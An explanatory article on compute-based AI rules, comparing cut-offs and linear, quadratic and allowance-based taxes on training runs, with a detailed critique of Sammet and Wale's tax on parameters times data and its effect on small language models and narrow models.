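# Functional forms for compute-based AI rules and their effect on small models

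## How the size of a training run is measured, and the shapes a rule can take

Compute-based AI rules are laws and proposals that tie a developer's duties or taxes to the amount of calculation used to make an AI model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, traces the first government adoption of such a rule to President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office. The European Union followed with its AI Act in June 2024. Both set a compute threshold and attached duties to models above it. Other proposals would tax training in proportion to its size, or at rates that rise with it, or would let the threshold change over time. The choice of shape can matter more to a small developer than to a large one, because two taxes that cost the biggest training run the same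 amount can differ a thousandfold in what they cost a modest language model.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A model is mostly a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training. The number of parameters is usually written N, though some proposals write P. A language model learns from tokens, pieces of text that average about four bytes in English. D is the number of tokens it processes in training, counting repeats. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single piece of arithmetic on decimal numbers, and training compute, C, is the total number of FLOP over the whole run. The journal article compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Chipmakers rate their chips in FLOP per second, which measures speed.

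For transformers, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, the three quantities follow a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6ND

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains where the six comes from. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations on the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, and about four on the backward pass, when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. Regulators use the same calculation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a worked example from the European Commission with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which matches 6ND to two digits. For mixtures of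 experts, which are models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of models, counts only the active parameters.

The same number can also be calculated from the hardware. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the duration of the run, and the share of peak speed the chips achieve. Nvidia's H100, a type of chip called a GPU, peaks near 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual number format. Language-model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of the peak, so a sustained 4 × 10^14 is a fair middle value. At that speed, the run above takes about 58,000 GPU-hours and costs roughly $120,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

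Neither route is exact, particularly for outsiders. Epoch AI calls an estimate "confident" if it expects the true figure to lie within a factor of three. An error of that size changes the amount due under a smooth tax, but near a cut-off it determines whether a developer has any duties at all. What belongs in the total is also unsettled. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the large first phase of a run, while a recital of the EU's AI Act also lists fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data.

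### Why parameters and data grow together

The approximation fixes the product of N and D and leaves the split open. A developer with 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP to spend could build a huge model and show it little text, or do the reverse. The standard guide to the split is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

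L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because natural text is never wholly predictable. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. Van Duijn and colleagues give the fitted values as E ≈ 1.69, A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28.

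For the 7-billion-parameter run, the two removable penalties are about 0.18 for parameters and 0.15 for data, or 0.33 in all. Suppose the developer has a hundred times the compute. If all of it goes into parameters, the sum falls to 0.19, and adding more parameters could never bring it below 0.15, because the data penalty stays the same. If all of it goes into data, the sum falls to 0.22. Using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data lowers the sum further, to 0.16, because neither penalty is left at its original size to limit the improvement.

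Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split in three ways. In each, the ideal N and D both grow roughly as the square root of compute, so a run with ten times the compute has about three times the parameters and three times the data. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. Their test case, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute budget. The result has held up under refitting. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15%, but they got a ratio near 20 under every reading.

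Developers sometimes depart from the ratio on purpose. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once customers are using it. Parameters and data can therefore substitute for each other to some degree, which is a problem for any rule that counts only one of them.

### Four example runs

Four training runs give a sense of the scale, and the comparisons that follow use them again.

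| Run | Parameters | Training data | Training compute | Chip bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer classifier | 800,000 | 7.2 GB of images | about 2 × 10^15 FLOP | under 1 cent |
| 7-billion-parameter language model | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | $120,000 |
| 10^25 run | about 290 billion | about 5.8 trillion tokens | 10^25 FLOP | $14 million |
| 10^26 run | about 910 billion | about 18 trillion tokens | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million |

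The cost estimates all assume $2 per GPU-hour and 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler estimate half as much for the two largest runs, $7 million and $70 million. They assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and their figures imply a sustained speed of about 7 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Both sets of estimates cover only the chips for the final run, not salaries or failed experiments. The parameter and token counts of the two largest runs follow from the 20-to-1 ratio, and a developer could choose different ones.

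The second row matches Meta's Llama 2 7B. The classifier comes from *Data Taxation* (Sammet and Wale, 2023), which proposes a tax on large training runs and uses the classifier as an example of a harmless model that a good tax should leave alone. It appears to be one of the networks from *CancerNet-SCa* (Lee, Pavlova and colleagues, 2020), which classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant.

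The classifier's training compute needs a separate calculation because 6ND does not fit it. The classifier is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, so each parameter is used many times per image. Lee and colleagues report 0.43 billion FLOP for one forward pass over one image, about 270 times the 1.6 million that two operations per parameter would give. Tripling the reported figure to include the backward pass, then multiplying by some 21,000 images and 80 passes through the data, gives a better estimate of roughly 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Using the 7.2 billion bytes as D in the formula gives a result around 16 times too high, even for a single pass. Parameters times data is a decent proxy for compute among language models, but a poor one across different kinds of network.

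The classifier is both small and narrow, two properties that are easy to confuse. A small model uses far less training compute than the frontier, meaning the largest runs of the day. A narrow model does one kind of task, at whatever size. The 7-billion-parameter language model is small but not narrow, since it can write about anything. Narrow models can also be large. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the European Commission draws its line for general-purpose models at 10^23 FLOP but leaves out specialised models above it, such as those for weather forecasting, transcription and gaming. Sammet and Wale worry about medical imaging and genomics, which often rely on vast datasets. A function of size alone, whatever its shape, gives the same result for a large weather model and a chatbot trained with the same compute, so telling them apart takes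 a second test.

### Why regulators count operations at all

The reasons for measuring training compute are practical, and Heim and Koessler discuss them at most length. A developer can calculate the compute of a planned run from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, and has good reason to when the chips cost millions. Outsiders can check the figure afterwards. A cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, without seeing the model or the data. Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report one estimate based on hardware and another based on parameters, so that a regulator can compare them. Tests of what a model can do would be a better guide to danger, but they can't be run until the model exists.

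Heim and Koessler add that using less compute to stay below a threshold generally makes the model worse, which removes much of the reason to evade the rule. Because compute rises with spending, a high threshold exempts start-ups and university groups.

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but that none of these links is tight. Erben and colleagues think the link to capability has weakened as developers move more of their effort beyond pre-training. Hooker, a critic to whom Heim and Koessler reply, doubts that compute is a usable proxy for risk and expects fixed thresholds to go out of date quickly. Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models for notification and testing, with the test results then determining most of the safety measures. This is a good argument for a cut-off that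 triggers fairly light duties. It is a weaker argument for a tax, because the compute figure alone determines what the developer pays and no later test corrects a mistake.

### The shapes, and who bears the burden

Let x be the size of a run and T the burden on it in dollars. Under a cut-off, T is zero below some size and jumps to a fixed amount F above it. F can be the cost of complying with a rule, such as the staff time for a safety report, which probably wouldn't take ten times longer for a run ten times larger. A linear tax is T = t·x, at a constant rate t. A linear tax with an allowance a applies only to the size above a, so T = t·(x − a) above a and zero below it. A convex tax grows faster than size does, as in T = q·x², where q is a constant. Sammet and Wale consider this quadratic tax and an exponential one before choosing a linear one.

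The cut-off can also move with the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues describe one set an order of magnitude below that run. If the largest run used 10^26 FLOP, the cut-off is 10^25. Once someone trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the cut-off rises to 10^26, and the rule no longer covers a developer whose run used 3 × 10^25.

This comparison of the fixed shapes assumes, only for illustration, that each one costs the 10^26 FLOP run $14 million, a tenth of its chip bill, and that the cut-off and the allowance are both 10^24 FLOP. The percentages are shares of each run's own chip bill.

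| Shape | 7-billion-parameter run | 10^25 run | 10^26 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, fixed cost | $0 | $14 million (100%) | $14 million (10%) |
| Linear | $12,000 (10%) | $1.4 million (10%) | $14 million (10%) |
| Linear above an allowance | $0 | $1.3 million (9%) | $14 million (10%) |
| Quadratic | $10 (0.008%) | $140,000 (1%) | $14 million (10%) |

The skin-cancer classifier owes nothing, or a small fraction of a cent, in every row.

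The dollar amounts are total charges, which a developer can use to judge whether a project is still affordable. A developer deciding whether to make a run slightly bigger cares about the charge on the next unit of compute. Under the linear tax, another dollar of chip time always adds 10 cents of tax. Under the quadratic tax, it adds 2 cents at 10^25 FLOP and 20 cents at 10^26. Under the cut-off, it adds nothing except at the line itself, where one more operation adds $14 million. The chips for a run of that size cost only $1.4 million, so a developer who had planned to land just above the line would do better to stop just below it.

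A rule is progressive if it takes a larger share of the training bill from larger runs, and regressive if it takes a smaller share. The quadratic tax is steeply progressive. The plain linear tax is neither, even though the 10^26 run pays over a thousand times as many dollars as the small language model. Adding an allowance makes the linear tax progressive, but mostly for runs near the allowance; by 10^25 FLOP the share is already 9% and can barely rise further. The cut-off spares every small run completely but is regressive among the runs it catches.

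These shares rise as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning GPUs doubles every 2.1 years. If a legislature sets a linear tax in dollars per FLOP and doesn't adjust it, a charge that starts at 10% of the training bill reaches 20% in about two years and 40% in about four, for both the small language model and the frontier run.

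## A tax proportional to parameters times data

Sammet and Wale's 2023 proposal is a linear tax on training with a specified formula and rate. They wrote it for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI roughly as capable as a person across most intellectual work. They wanted to make the largest language models ruinously expensive while barely affecting anything else. The tax barely affects very tiny models, but it is about as ruinous for a modest language model as for a giant one, and no rate can be ruinous for only the giant one.

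### Why not a flat fee per byte

Proposals to tax data date back 15 years or more, according to a talk published as Marquette Today's *Can tax policy help us control artificial intelligence* (2025). The simplest version charges a flat fee for every byte of training data. Sammet and Wale reject it because it would fall heavily on medical imaging and genomics. A researcher who only wanted to count the most common English words on the internet would have to process the whole internet, and would owe as much as a company training a chatbot on the same pages.

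Suppose the fee for 45 terabytes of text were $1 billion, the target used later in the paper, or about $22,000 per gigabyte. The fee for the skin-cancer classifier, with its 7.2 GB of images, would then be $160,000, while its chip bill would be less than a cent.

Their remedy is to multiply the data by the number of parameters. The classifier has 800,000 of them and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion, so the classifier's rate per byte falls to about 1/220,000 of GPT-3's. The word count has no parameters in the ordinary sense. (A strict inspector could call a list of a million word frequencies a million-parameter model. At the rate derived below, 45 TB of text would then cost the researcher $5,700.)

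### The formula

Let i stand for the model's state before a round of training and f for its state afterwards. For that round the developer owes

Tax(P, D_i, D_f) = Φ_f(P, D_f) − Φ_i(P, D_i)

where the fee for either state s is

Φ_s(P, D_s) = max[f₁(P) · f₂(D_s) · γ − cap, 0]

Φ (phi) is the total fee attached to a model at a given point in its history. Developers pay only the difference between the fee after training and the fee before it, so that nobody pays twice for the same work. P is the number of parameters. D_i and D_f measure data in bytes, whereas the formula for training compute uses tokens. The functions f₁ and f₂ determine how steeply the fee rises with parameters and with data. Sammet and Wale choose f(x) = x for both, after considering steeper curves in an appendix.

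γ, or gamma, is the price, and it depends on the type of data. They give its unit as currency per byte, but with both functions linear it has to be dollars per parameter per byte.

The "cap" is a dollar allowance subtracted from the fee, and the max[…, 0] keeps the result from going negative. Despite its name, it does not limit how much a large developer pays.

One definition needs repair. They describe D_f as the data the model is trained on "in this instance", which taken literally means only the new data. A lab that added 1 GB to a model already trained on 45 TB would then be owed a refund of nearly $1 billion. Elsewhere they insist that earlier data must count, and they reduce the linear case to a charge on whatever data is new. D_f must therefore be the running total. For a model trained from scratch with no allowance, everything collapses to

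Tax = γ · P · D

### What γ can and cannot do

Sammet and Wale say images should have a lower γ than text to correct for images taking up more bytes. But γ is also the only term that could distinguish a genome model from a chatbot of the same size. A genome model with 7 billion parameters and 8 TB of data would owe the same tax as the 7-billion-parameter language model unless a regulator set a separate γ for genomes. So the formula keeps the tax low for narrow models with few parameters, but relief for large narrow models is at the regulator's discretion.

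The proposal gives no value of γ for anything but text and doesn't explain how to tax a mixture of data types. The natural extension would be to charge each type at its own rate and add up the charges. But general-purpose models also learn from images, so a low image rate meant to help hospitals would also lower the tax on those models.

Bytes are also an inconsistent measure of data. Lee and colleagues shrank most of their images to 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour channels, before training. At one byte per colour value, their 17,327 training images come to 2.6 GB, a little over a third of the 7.2 GB in the proposal. For text, the byte count depends on the language. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, a Hindi letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so a lab in India training on Hindi would pay three times as much per letter.

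### Where the rate comes from

To get a value for γ, Sammet and Wale take a model they call ChatGPT, with 175 billion parameters and 45 TB of text, and ask what rate would produce a tax of $1 billion:

γ = 10^9 / (1.75 × 10^11 × 4.5 × 10^13) ≈ 1.27 × 10^−16 dollars per parameter-byte

They then apply the same rate to the skin-cancer classifier:

8 × 10^5 × 7.2 × 10^9 × 1.27 × 10^−16 ≈ $0.73

They estimate that the billion dollars is 200 times what the language model cost to train. The contrast with 73 cents is their main evidence that the tax would spare narrow AI.

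The arithmetic is right, but 45 TB is not the size of GPT-3's training data. They took the figure from a blog post about GPT-3. The original paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), gives 45 TB as the compressed size of the download from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, before filtering. Filtering reduced it to 570 GB. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens drawn from a mixture of this filtered data, two collections of books, Wikipedia and a set of web pages called WebText2.

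GPT-3 trained on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text but went over Wikipedia 3.4 times. The distinct text it saw adds up to about 240 billion tokens, the same figure that Faivre and Cen (2026) report in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. The table keeps the $1 billion target for GPT-3 and changes only what counts as its data, assuming four bytes per token.

| What counts as GPT-3's data | Size | γ, in dollars per parameter-byte | Tax on the classifier | Tax on the 7-billion-parameter model |
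|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl before filtering | 45 TB | 1.27 × 10^−16 | $0.73 | $7.1 million |
| All text processed, with repeats | 1.2 TB | 4.8 × 10^−15 | $27 | $270 million |
| Distinct text seen in training | 0.96 TB | 6.0 × 10^−15 | $34 | $330 million |
| Common Crawl after filtering | 570 GB | 1.0 × 10^−14 | $58 | $560 million |

γ moves by a factor of between 38 and 79. The last row may overstate the correction. Brown and colleagues equate the 570 GB with about 400 billion tokens, or 1.4 bytes each, well short of the usual four, so that figure is probably a compressed size too. A law would have to say whether zipping a file reduces the tax on it.

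The mistake hardly matters for the classifier, since $58 is still trivial for a research group, but it matters a great deal in the last column. A regulator who wanted GPT-3 to owe $1 billion, and who measured its data correctly, would charge hundreds of millions of dollars for a model that takes $120,000 of chip time. If the regulator kept the published γ instead, GPT-3 would owe about $27 million. The calculations below use the published rate, which is the lowest of the four.

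### Nearly a flat tax on computation

For a language model that goes through its data once, this tax is close to a fixed price per operation. A run on D tokens uses about 4D bytes, so the tax is γ × P × 4D. Training compute is about 6 × P × D. Dividing one by the other removes both P and D:

Tax ≈ (4/6) · γ · C ≈ 8.5 × 10^−17 dollars per FLOP

The tax at 10^26 FLOP is $8.5 billion. The last column below adds an allowance of $85 million, the tax on 10^24 FLOP.

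| Run | Chip bill | Tax, no allowance | Tax as a multiple of chip bill | Tax with an $85 million allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer classifier | about 0.3 cents | $0.73 | about 260 | $0 |
| 7-billion-parameter language model | $120,000 | $7.1 million | 61 | $0 |
| 10^25 run | $14 million | $850 million | 61 | $760 million |
| 10^26 run | $140 million | $8.5 billion | 61 | $8.4 billion |

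The developer of any language model would owe 61 times its chip bill in tax. Sammet and Wale checked that the tax is small in dollars for tiny models, but it is not progressive. A group that spent $120,000 on a training run would owe another $7 million in tax. Cutting the rate to one the group could afford, say a tenth of its chip bill, would also cut a frontier developer's tax to a tenth of its chip bill, and no frontier company would slow down for that.

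Only a narrow range of models would escape the tax through small size alone. Training with about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP would incur a tax of $1,000, and that is enough compute to train a language model with about 310 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of model to study how performance changes with scale. The smallest, with 125 million parameters, would owe $19,000 on roughly $310 of chip time.

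The classifier's tax is the highest relative to its cost, because parameters times bytes overstates its computation. At the flat price per FLOP, the tax would be about 17 cents, but the difference is too small to make anyone abandon a cancer project.

### Where the equivalence breaks

Repetition is the largest loophole. A tax on the size of a dataset counts each byte once, however often the developer trains on it, so ten passes over the same text mean ten times the computation for the same tax. Repeated passes are not unusual. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering (2026)* describes experiments on a pool of 670 million tokens of web text, in which models with at least 330 million parameters did better when trained on the whole pool than on any of five filtered versions, given enough passes. The developer of a 330-million-parameter model would owe about $112 for the pool, whether it trained the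 model for one pass or a hundred.

Sammet and Wale's formula uses the size of the dataset, but their enforcement plan has chip logs record "how much data was put through the system", which would include repeats. If repeats counted, the tax on the classifier, which Lee and colleagues trained for 80 passes over its dataset, would be nearly $60.

The proposal counts all the parameters in the final model, even though a mixture of experts uses only some of them for each token. If a developer trained a mixture of experts with 290 billion parameters on the same text as the 10^25 run, and the model used a tenth of its parameters at a time, the developer would owe the same $850 million for about a tenth of the computation. The tax therefore penalises a design meant to save money on chips.

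Training on long passages, by contrast, takes computation that the tax doesn't count. The compute formula in *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, has a term that grows with passage length, because the model compares each token with others in the passage. No parameter corresponds to these comparisons, so the tax stays the same when passages get longer but the total amount of data doesn't change. For a model shaped like Meta's Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers each 4,096 numbers wide, the term adds about 16% to the computation at passages of 4,096 tokens and more than doubles it at 32,768.

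A smaller discrepancy arguably favours the proposal. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports about 8.32 operations per parameter per token in its own runs, where the usual formula gives six. Most of the excess came from a technique that saves chip memory by repeating parts of the calculation. A tax on parameters times data would not charge a lab for those repeated operations, as a tax on measured FLOP would.

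### The exemptions

Sammet and Wale set the allowance to zero in their examples but expect a real tax to include one. If the allowance took $85 million off the fee, the tax would be zero for the 7-billion-parameter model, 55 times the chip bill for the 10^25 run, and 60 times the chip bill for the 10^26 run. Most of the protection for small developers therefore comes from the allowance, whose size the proposal does not specify.

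Their appendix offers two other ways to spare small models, both based on parameters alone. The first subtracts a fixed number σ, sigma, from the parameter count:

f₁(P) = max(0, P − σ)

If σ is 10 billion, a model with 7 billion parameters pays nothing, and one with 11 billion pays as though it had 1 billion. The charge starts at zero and climbs smoothly. They regard it as a drawback that every larger model also gets 10 billion parameters free, for ever, and so they suggest a second version:

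f₁(P) = 0 for P < σ, and f₁(P) = P for P > σ

The discount now disappears at the threshold, so the charge jumps. The developer of a model with about 10 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would owe nothing if the model were just below the threshold and $10 million if it were just above. The chip time to train it costs about $170,000. Faivre and Cen warn that size thresholds of this sort are brittle and "invite restructuring around the cutoff". Here, a developer could avoid the charge by removing a few parameters.

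The smooth version is better because the jump prevents only a small loss of revenue. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the smooth version loses less than 6% of the revenue, and raising γ by about 6% recovers it.

More seriously, the tax no longer tracks computation under either version. Meta's Llama 3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as GPT-3, but it would be untaxed under both because it has fewer than 10 billion parameters. An allowance on the whole product of parameters and data would avoid this problem.

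### A small laboratory that adapts a large model

Few small developers train a language model from scratch. Far more take a large model that someone else has released and train it a little further on their own data. The tax they would owe under the formula depends on the meaning of P, which Sammet and Wale describe in two ways. When explaining the idea, they refer to "the number of parameters being updated during the training process", but their list of symbols defines P as the number of parameters in the final model.

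Take a lab that adapts a 175-billion-parameter open model with 1 GB of medical text. If all the parameters count, it owes

1.75 × 10^11 × 10^9 × 1.27 × 10^−16 ≈ $22,000

on about $370 of chip time. With a 7-billion-parameter model it would owe about $890. These are survivable sums for a company, less so for a graduate student who wants to try twenty variations.

If only updated parameters count, the tax can fall to almost nothing. Many labs freeze the original model and train a small add-on to it. With an add-on a thousandth the size of the model, the tax falls to $22. The computation falls by only about a third, because every token still has to pass through the frozen model and the error signal still has to pass back through it. This interpretation helps small labs, but a large company could get the same discount on much bigger projects.

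The allowance doesn't reduce the $22,000. Suppose the allowance is $85 million. The original developer has already used it up, so the fees before and after adaptation are both far above $85 million, and the allowance cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The lab therefore pays from the first byte of data, while another lab that trained a small model from scratch, with the same product of parameters and data, would pay nothing. This looks like an oversight. A separate allowance for each developer would fix it, but would also encourage large companies to split their work among subsidiaries.

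Faivre and Cen argue that almost every company that builds on someone else's model has to train it further to suit its purpose, and that a tax on any form of training could push those companies towards using models without further training. That would be bad for safety as well as business if the extra training makes a model more reliable in a hospital.

The subtraction also protects incumbents. A company that trained a 10^25 model before the law took effect would pay only for data added afterwards, about $85 million for 10% more data. A newcomer starting from nothing would pay the full $850 million to catch up. Sammet and Wale concede that nobody could tax existing models retroactively, but suggest that the revenue could go to reducing inequality in AI research. That probably wouldn't help a start-up priced out of the market much.

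### Enforcement and splitting

To collect the tax, Sammet and Wale would require developers to write a risk analysis, label each model with the data used to train it, keep a laboratory notebook, and store chip logs for at least a year. Deleting the logging function would count as serious tax evasion. An international body, perhaps under the United Nations, could oversee the rates. The risk analysis for an ordinary model could be a single PDF, but even an hour of paperwork costs far more than the 73 cents the classifier owes. Faivre and Cen see an advantage in taxes because small firms already have the accounts and habits needed to pay them, but those accounts don't include chip logs or lab notebooks.

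The proposal appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, where a reader posting as kpurens raised two practical objections in reply to Sammet and Wale. One was that developers would rent servers in a permissive country. As a precedent, kpurens said that carbon taxes had never been widely adopted around the world. That claim is now too pessimistic. According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), 87 pricing policies cover just over 29% of global greenhouse gas emissions, at an average of nearly $21 per tonne of carbon dioxide. But a tax that covered 29% of the world's data centres would not stop a training run, because the developer could move it to the other 71% and avoid a tax of 61 times its chip bill.

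Another reader thought computation would be easier to police than carbon because large data centres are few and concentrated. This is a fair point about detection, but easier detection helps only if the countries hosting the data centres join in.

The second objection from kpurens was that a developer could train a large model as several smaller ones and combine them into an ensemble. Under the plain linear tax this saves nothing, because ten models with a tenth of the parameters each, all trained on the full dataset, are taxed the same total amount as the original. Splitting the model saves money only when there is an exemption. With the $85 million allowance, a developer who split a 10^26 FLOP run into a hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP would owe nothing instead of $8.4 billion.

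A follow-up comment asked whether anyone could build AGI-level systems that way, since a model may need to be large during training to learn complicated things. The Chinchilla scaling law lends this doubt some support. A well-balanced run of 10^24 FLOP has about twice as much removable loss as one of 10^26 FLOP (0.23 against 0.11), and training a hundred separate copies leaves each at 0.23. Combining their answers would recover some of the difference, but it is hard to say how much. Developers would try to find out with $8.4 billion at stake, so the rule would need to treat models trained for joint use as one model.

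### Is a training run like a tonne of carbon?

Sammet and Wale call their charge a Pigouvian tax, meaning one that makes people pay for the harm their activity does to others. The carbon tax is the standard example. Faivre and Cen likewise count catastrophic risk from frontier AI among the harms that developers impose on everyone else.

In the most serious reply on the forum, a commenter disputed the analogy with motorists. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one, so it makes sense for them to pay a thousand times as much in total. But the first company to train a new generation of model adds to the danger by pushing the frontier forward, and those that follow with similar or weaker models add much less. The commenter argued that once GPT-5 exists, charging a billion dollars to train something like ChatGPT hardly affects the risk of catastrophe, and suggested a levy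 tied to the current state of the art.

About 1,200 copies of the 7-billion-parameter run add up to 10^26 FLOP, so under a linear tax their developers would together owe $8.5 billion, the same as one frontier company. That is about right if the harm is electricity use. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) stresses that every FLOP needs power and cooling, and those costs add up across developers, large and small. But the equal bill is strange if the harm is loss of control over a highly capable system, since none of the 1,200 models could cause it. A linear tax therefore suits electricity use much better than loss of control, which is the problem Sammet and Wale set out to solve.

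The objection rests on the assumption that risk depends on a model's size relative to the frontier, and its author said they were open to changing their mind. Weaker models can still do harm if a great many people misuse them. But that harm would come from the number of users and the model's safeguards, and the formula includes neither.

γ is also not based on an estimate of damage. A Pigouvian rate equals the harm done by one more unit of the taxed activity, but Faivre and Cen regard the probability and size of a catastrophe as inherently speculative. Sammet and Wale chose $1 billion as a deterrent. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* applies the same Pigouvian principle but argues that a subsidy may be in order, because other developers learn from each training run.

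Sammet and Wale hope to spend the tax proceeds on a basic income or on safety research. But Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* that slowing AI conflicts with raising revenue, since a tax that stops the activity collects nothing. At 61 times the cost of the chips, the tax would mostly work as a ban. The forum commenter thought that fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of winning the race to AGI, and that perhaps twenty could advance the field at all. Because there were so few to watch, the commenter preferred requiring them to get permission from an international body.

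## Charging for parameters alone or for data alone

A tax on parameters times data follows computation fairly closely, but a regulator has to check two numbers to collect it. A charge on parameters alone or data alone would be simpler. Anyone with a copy of a finished model can count its parameters, and a fee per token sounds natural to people who think developers should buy their training data. But both charges are heaviest, relative to cost, for small language models, and developers can avoid much of either one by using more of the input that isn't charged for.

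### Why the tax grows only with the square root of compute

Suppose developers keep to about 20 tokens per parameter. Then D = 20N, and the formula for training compute becomes

C ≈ 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

A tax of t dollars per parameter therefore comes to

T = t·N ≈ t·√(C/120)

A developer with a hundred times the compute trains a model with ten times the parameters, and so pays ten times as much under a tax on parameters. Its chip bill is a hundred times larger, so the tax is only a tenth as large relative to that bill. A tax per token has the same effect, because data grows in proportion to parameters.

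If the tax is proportional to a power of the parameter count, N^k, it grows with compute as C^(k/2). At k = 2, the tax is the same share of every developer's chip bill, and it is progressive only when k is above 2. A tax proportional to N^1.5 is therefore regressive, even though it rises faster than the parameter count.

This depends on the ratio of tokens to parameters staying roughly constant as runs get larger, and it seems to. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the best ratio falls by only about 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) estimated that the ideal parameter count grows as compute to the power of 0.51, with a standard error of 0.02 on the exponent.

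Each rate in the table is set so that the charge on the 10^26 run is $14 million, as in the earlier comparison of shapes. The parameter charge is then about $15 per million parameters, and the data charge is about 77 cents per million tokens ($190 per gigabyte). The percentages are shares of each run's chip bill.

| Run | Tax on parameters | Tax on data |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-cancer classifier | $12 | $1,400 |
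| 7-billion-parameter language model | $110,000 (90%) | $1.5 million (1,300%) |
| 10^25 run | $4.4 million (32%) | $4.4 million (32%) |
| 10^26 run | $14 million (10%) | $14 million (10%) |

The small language model's developer would owe much more under the data tax than under the parameter tax because it trained the model on 286 tokens per parameter. A balanced model with the same compute would have 26 billion parameters, and its developer would owe about $410,000 under either tax, roughly 3.5 times the chip bill.

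An allowance would protect the smallest models but put the heaviest relative burden on mid-sized developers. Exempting the first 10 billion parameters would spare the 7-billion-parameter model entirely. Above 10 billion, the tax as a share of the chip bill is proportional to (N − 10 billion)/N², where N is the number of parameters. This share peaks at 20 billion parameters and then falls.

Real models stray from the ratio, so a parameter tax can charge less for a model that used more compute. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission estimates the compute behind eight unnamed models of roughly a billion parameters. One language model with 1 billion parameters took 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly nine times as much as another with 3.8 billion. At the rate above, the smaller model would owe $15,000 and the larger one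 $58,000. The problem is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has risen 3.1-fold a year since 2022.

### Swapping one ingredient for the other

How much would a developer lose by shifting from the taxed ingredient to the free one? The Chinchilla scaling law gives an answer, but the original constants are a poor guide. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original paper's figures and refitted the curve. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and its results implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with the 20 that Chinchilla itself used. Their version is

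L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Take Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its parameter penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty 0.0752, or 0.1567 together. Halving the parameters multiplies the first penalty by 2^0.3478, raising it to 0.1037. To keep the loss where it was, the data penalty has to fall to 0.0530, which takes

(0.0752/0.0530)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 2.6

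times as much data. Compute follows the product of the two, so it rises by a factor of 0.5 × 2.6, or 30%. The same steps in the other direction show that halving the data takes 2.4 times the parameters and 22% more compute.

| Version, all with the same loss | Parameters | Tokens | Chip bill | Tax on parameters | Tax on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | $820,000 | $1.1 million | $1.1 million |
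| Half the parameters | 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | $1.1 million | $540,000 | $2.8 million |
| Half the data | 170 billion | 0.7 trillion | $990,000 | $2.6 million | $540,000 |

Under the parameter tax, a developer who halves the parameters and adds data to compensate saves about $540,000 in tax and spends $250,000 more on chip time. Under the data tax, halving the data and adding parameters saves the same amount in tax for $180,000 of extra chip time. Under a tax on parameters times data, either swap raises the tax along with the compute, so neither saves money.

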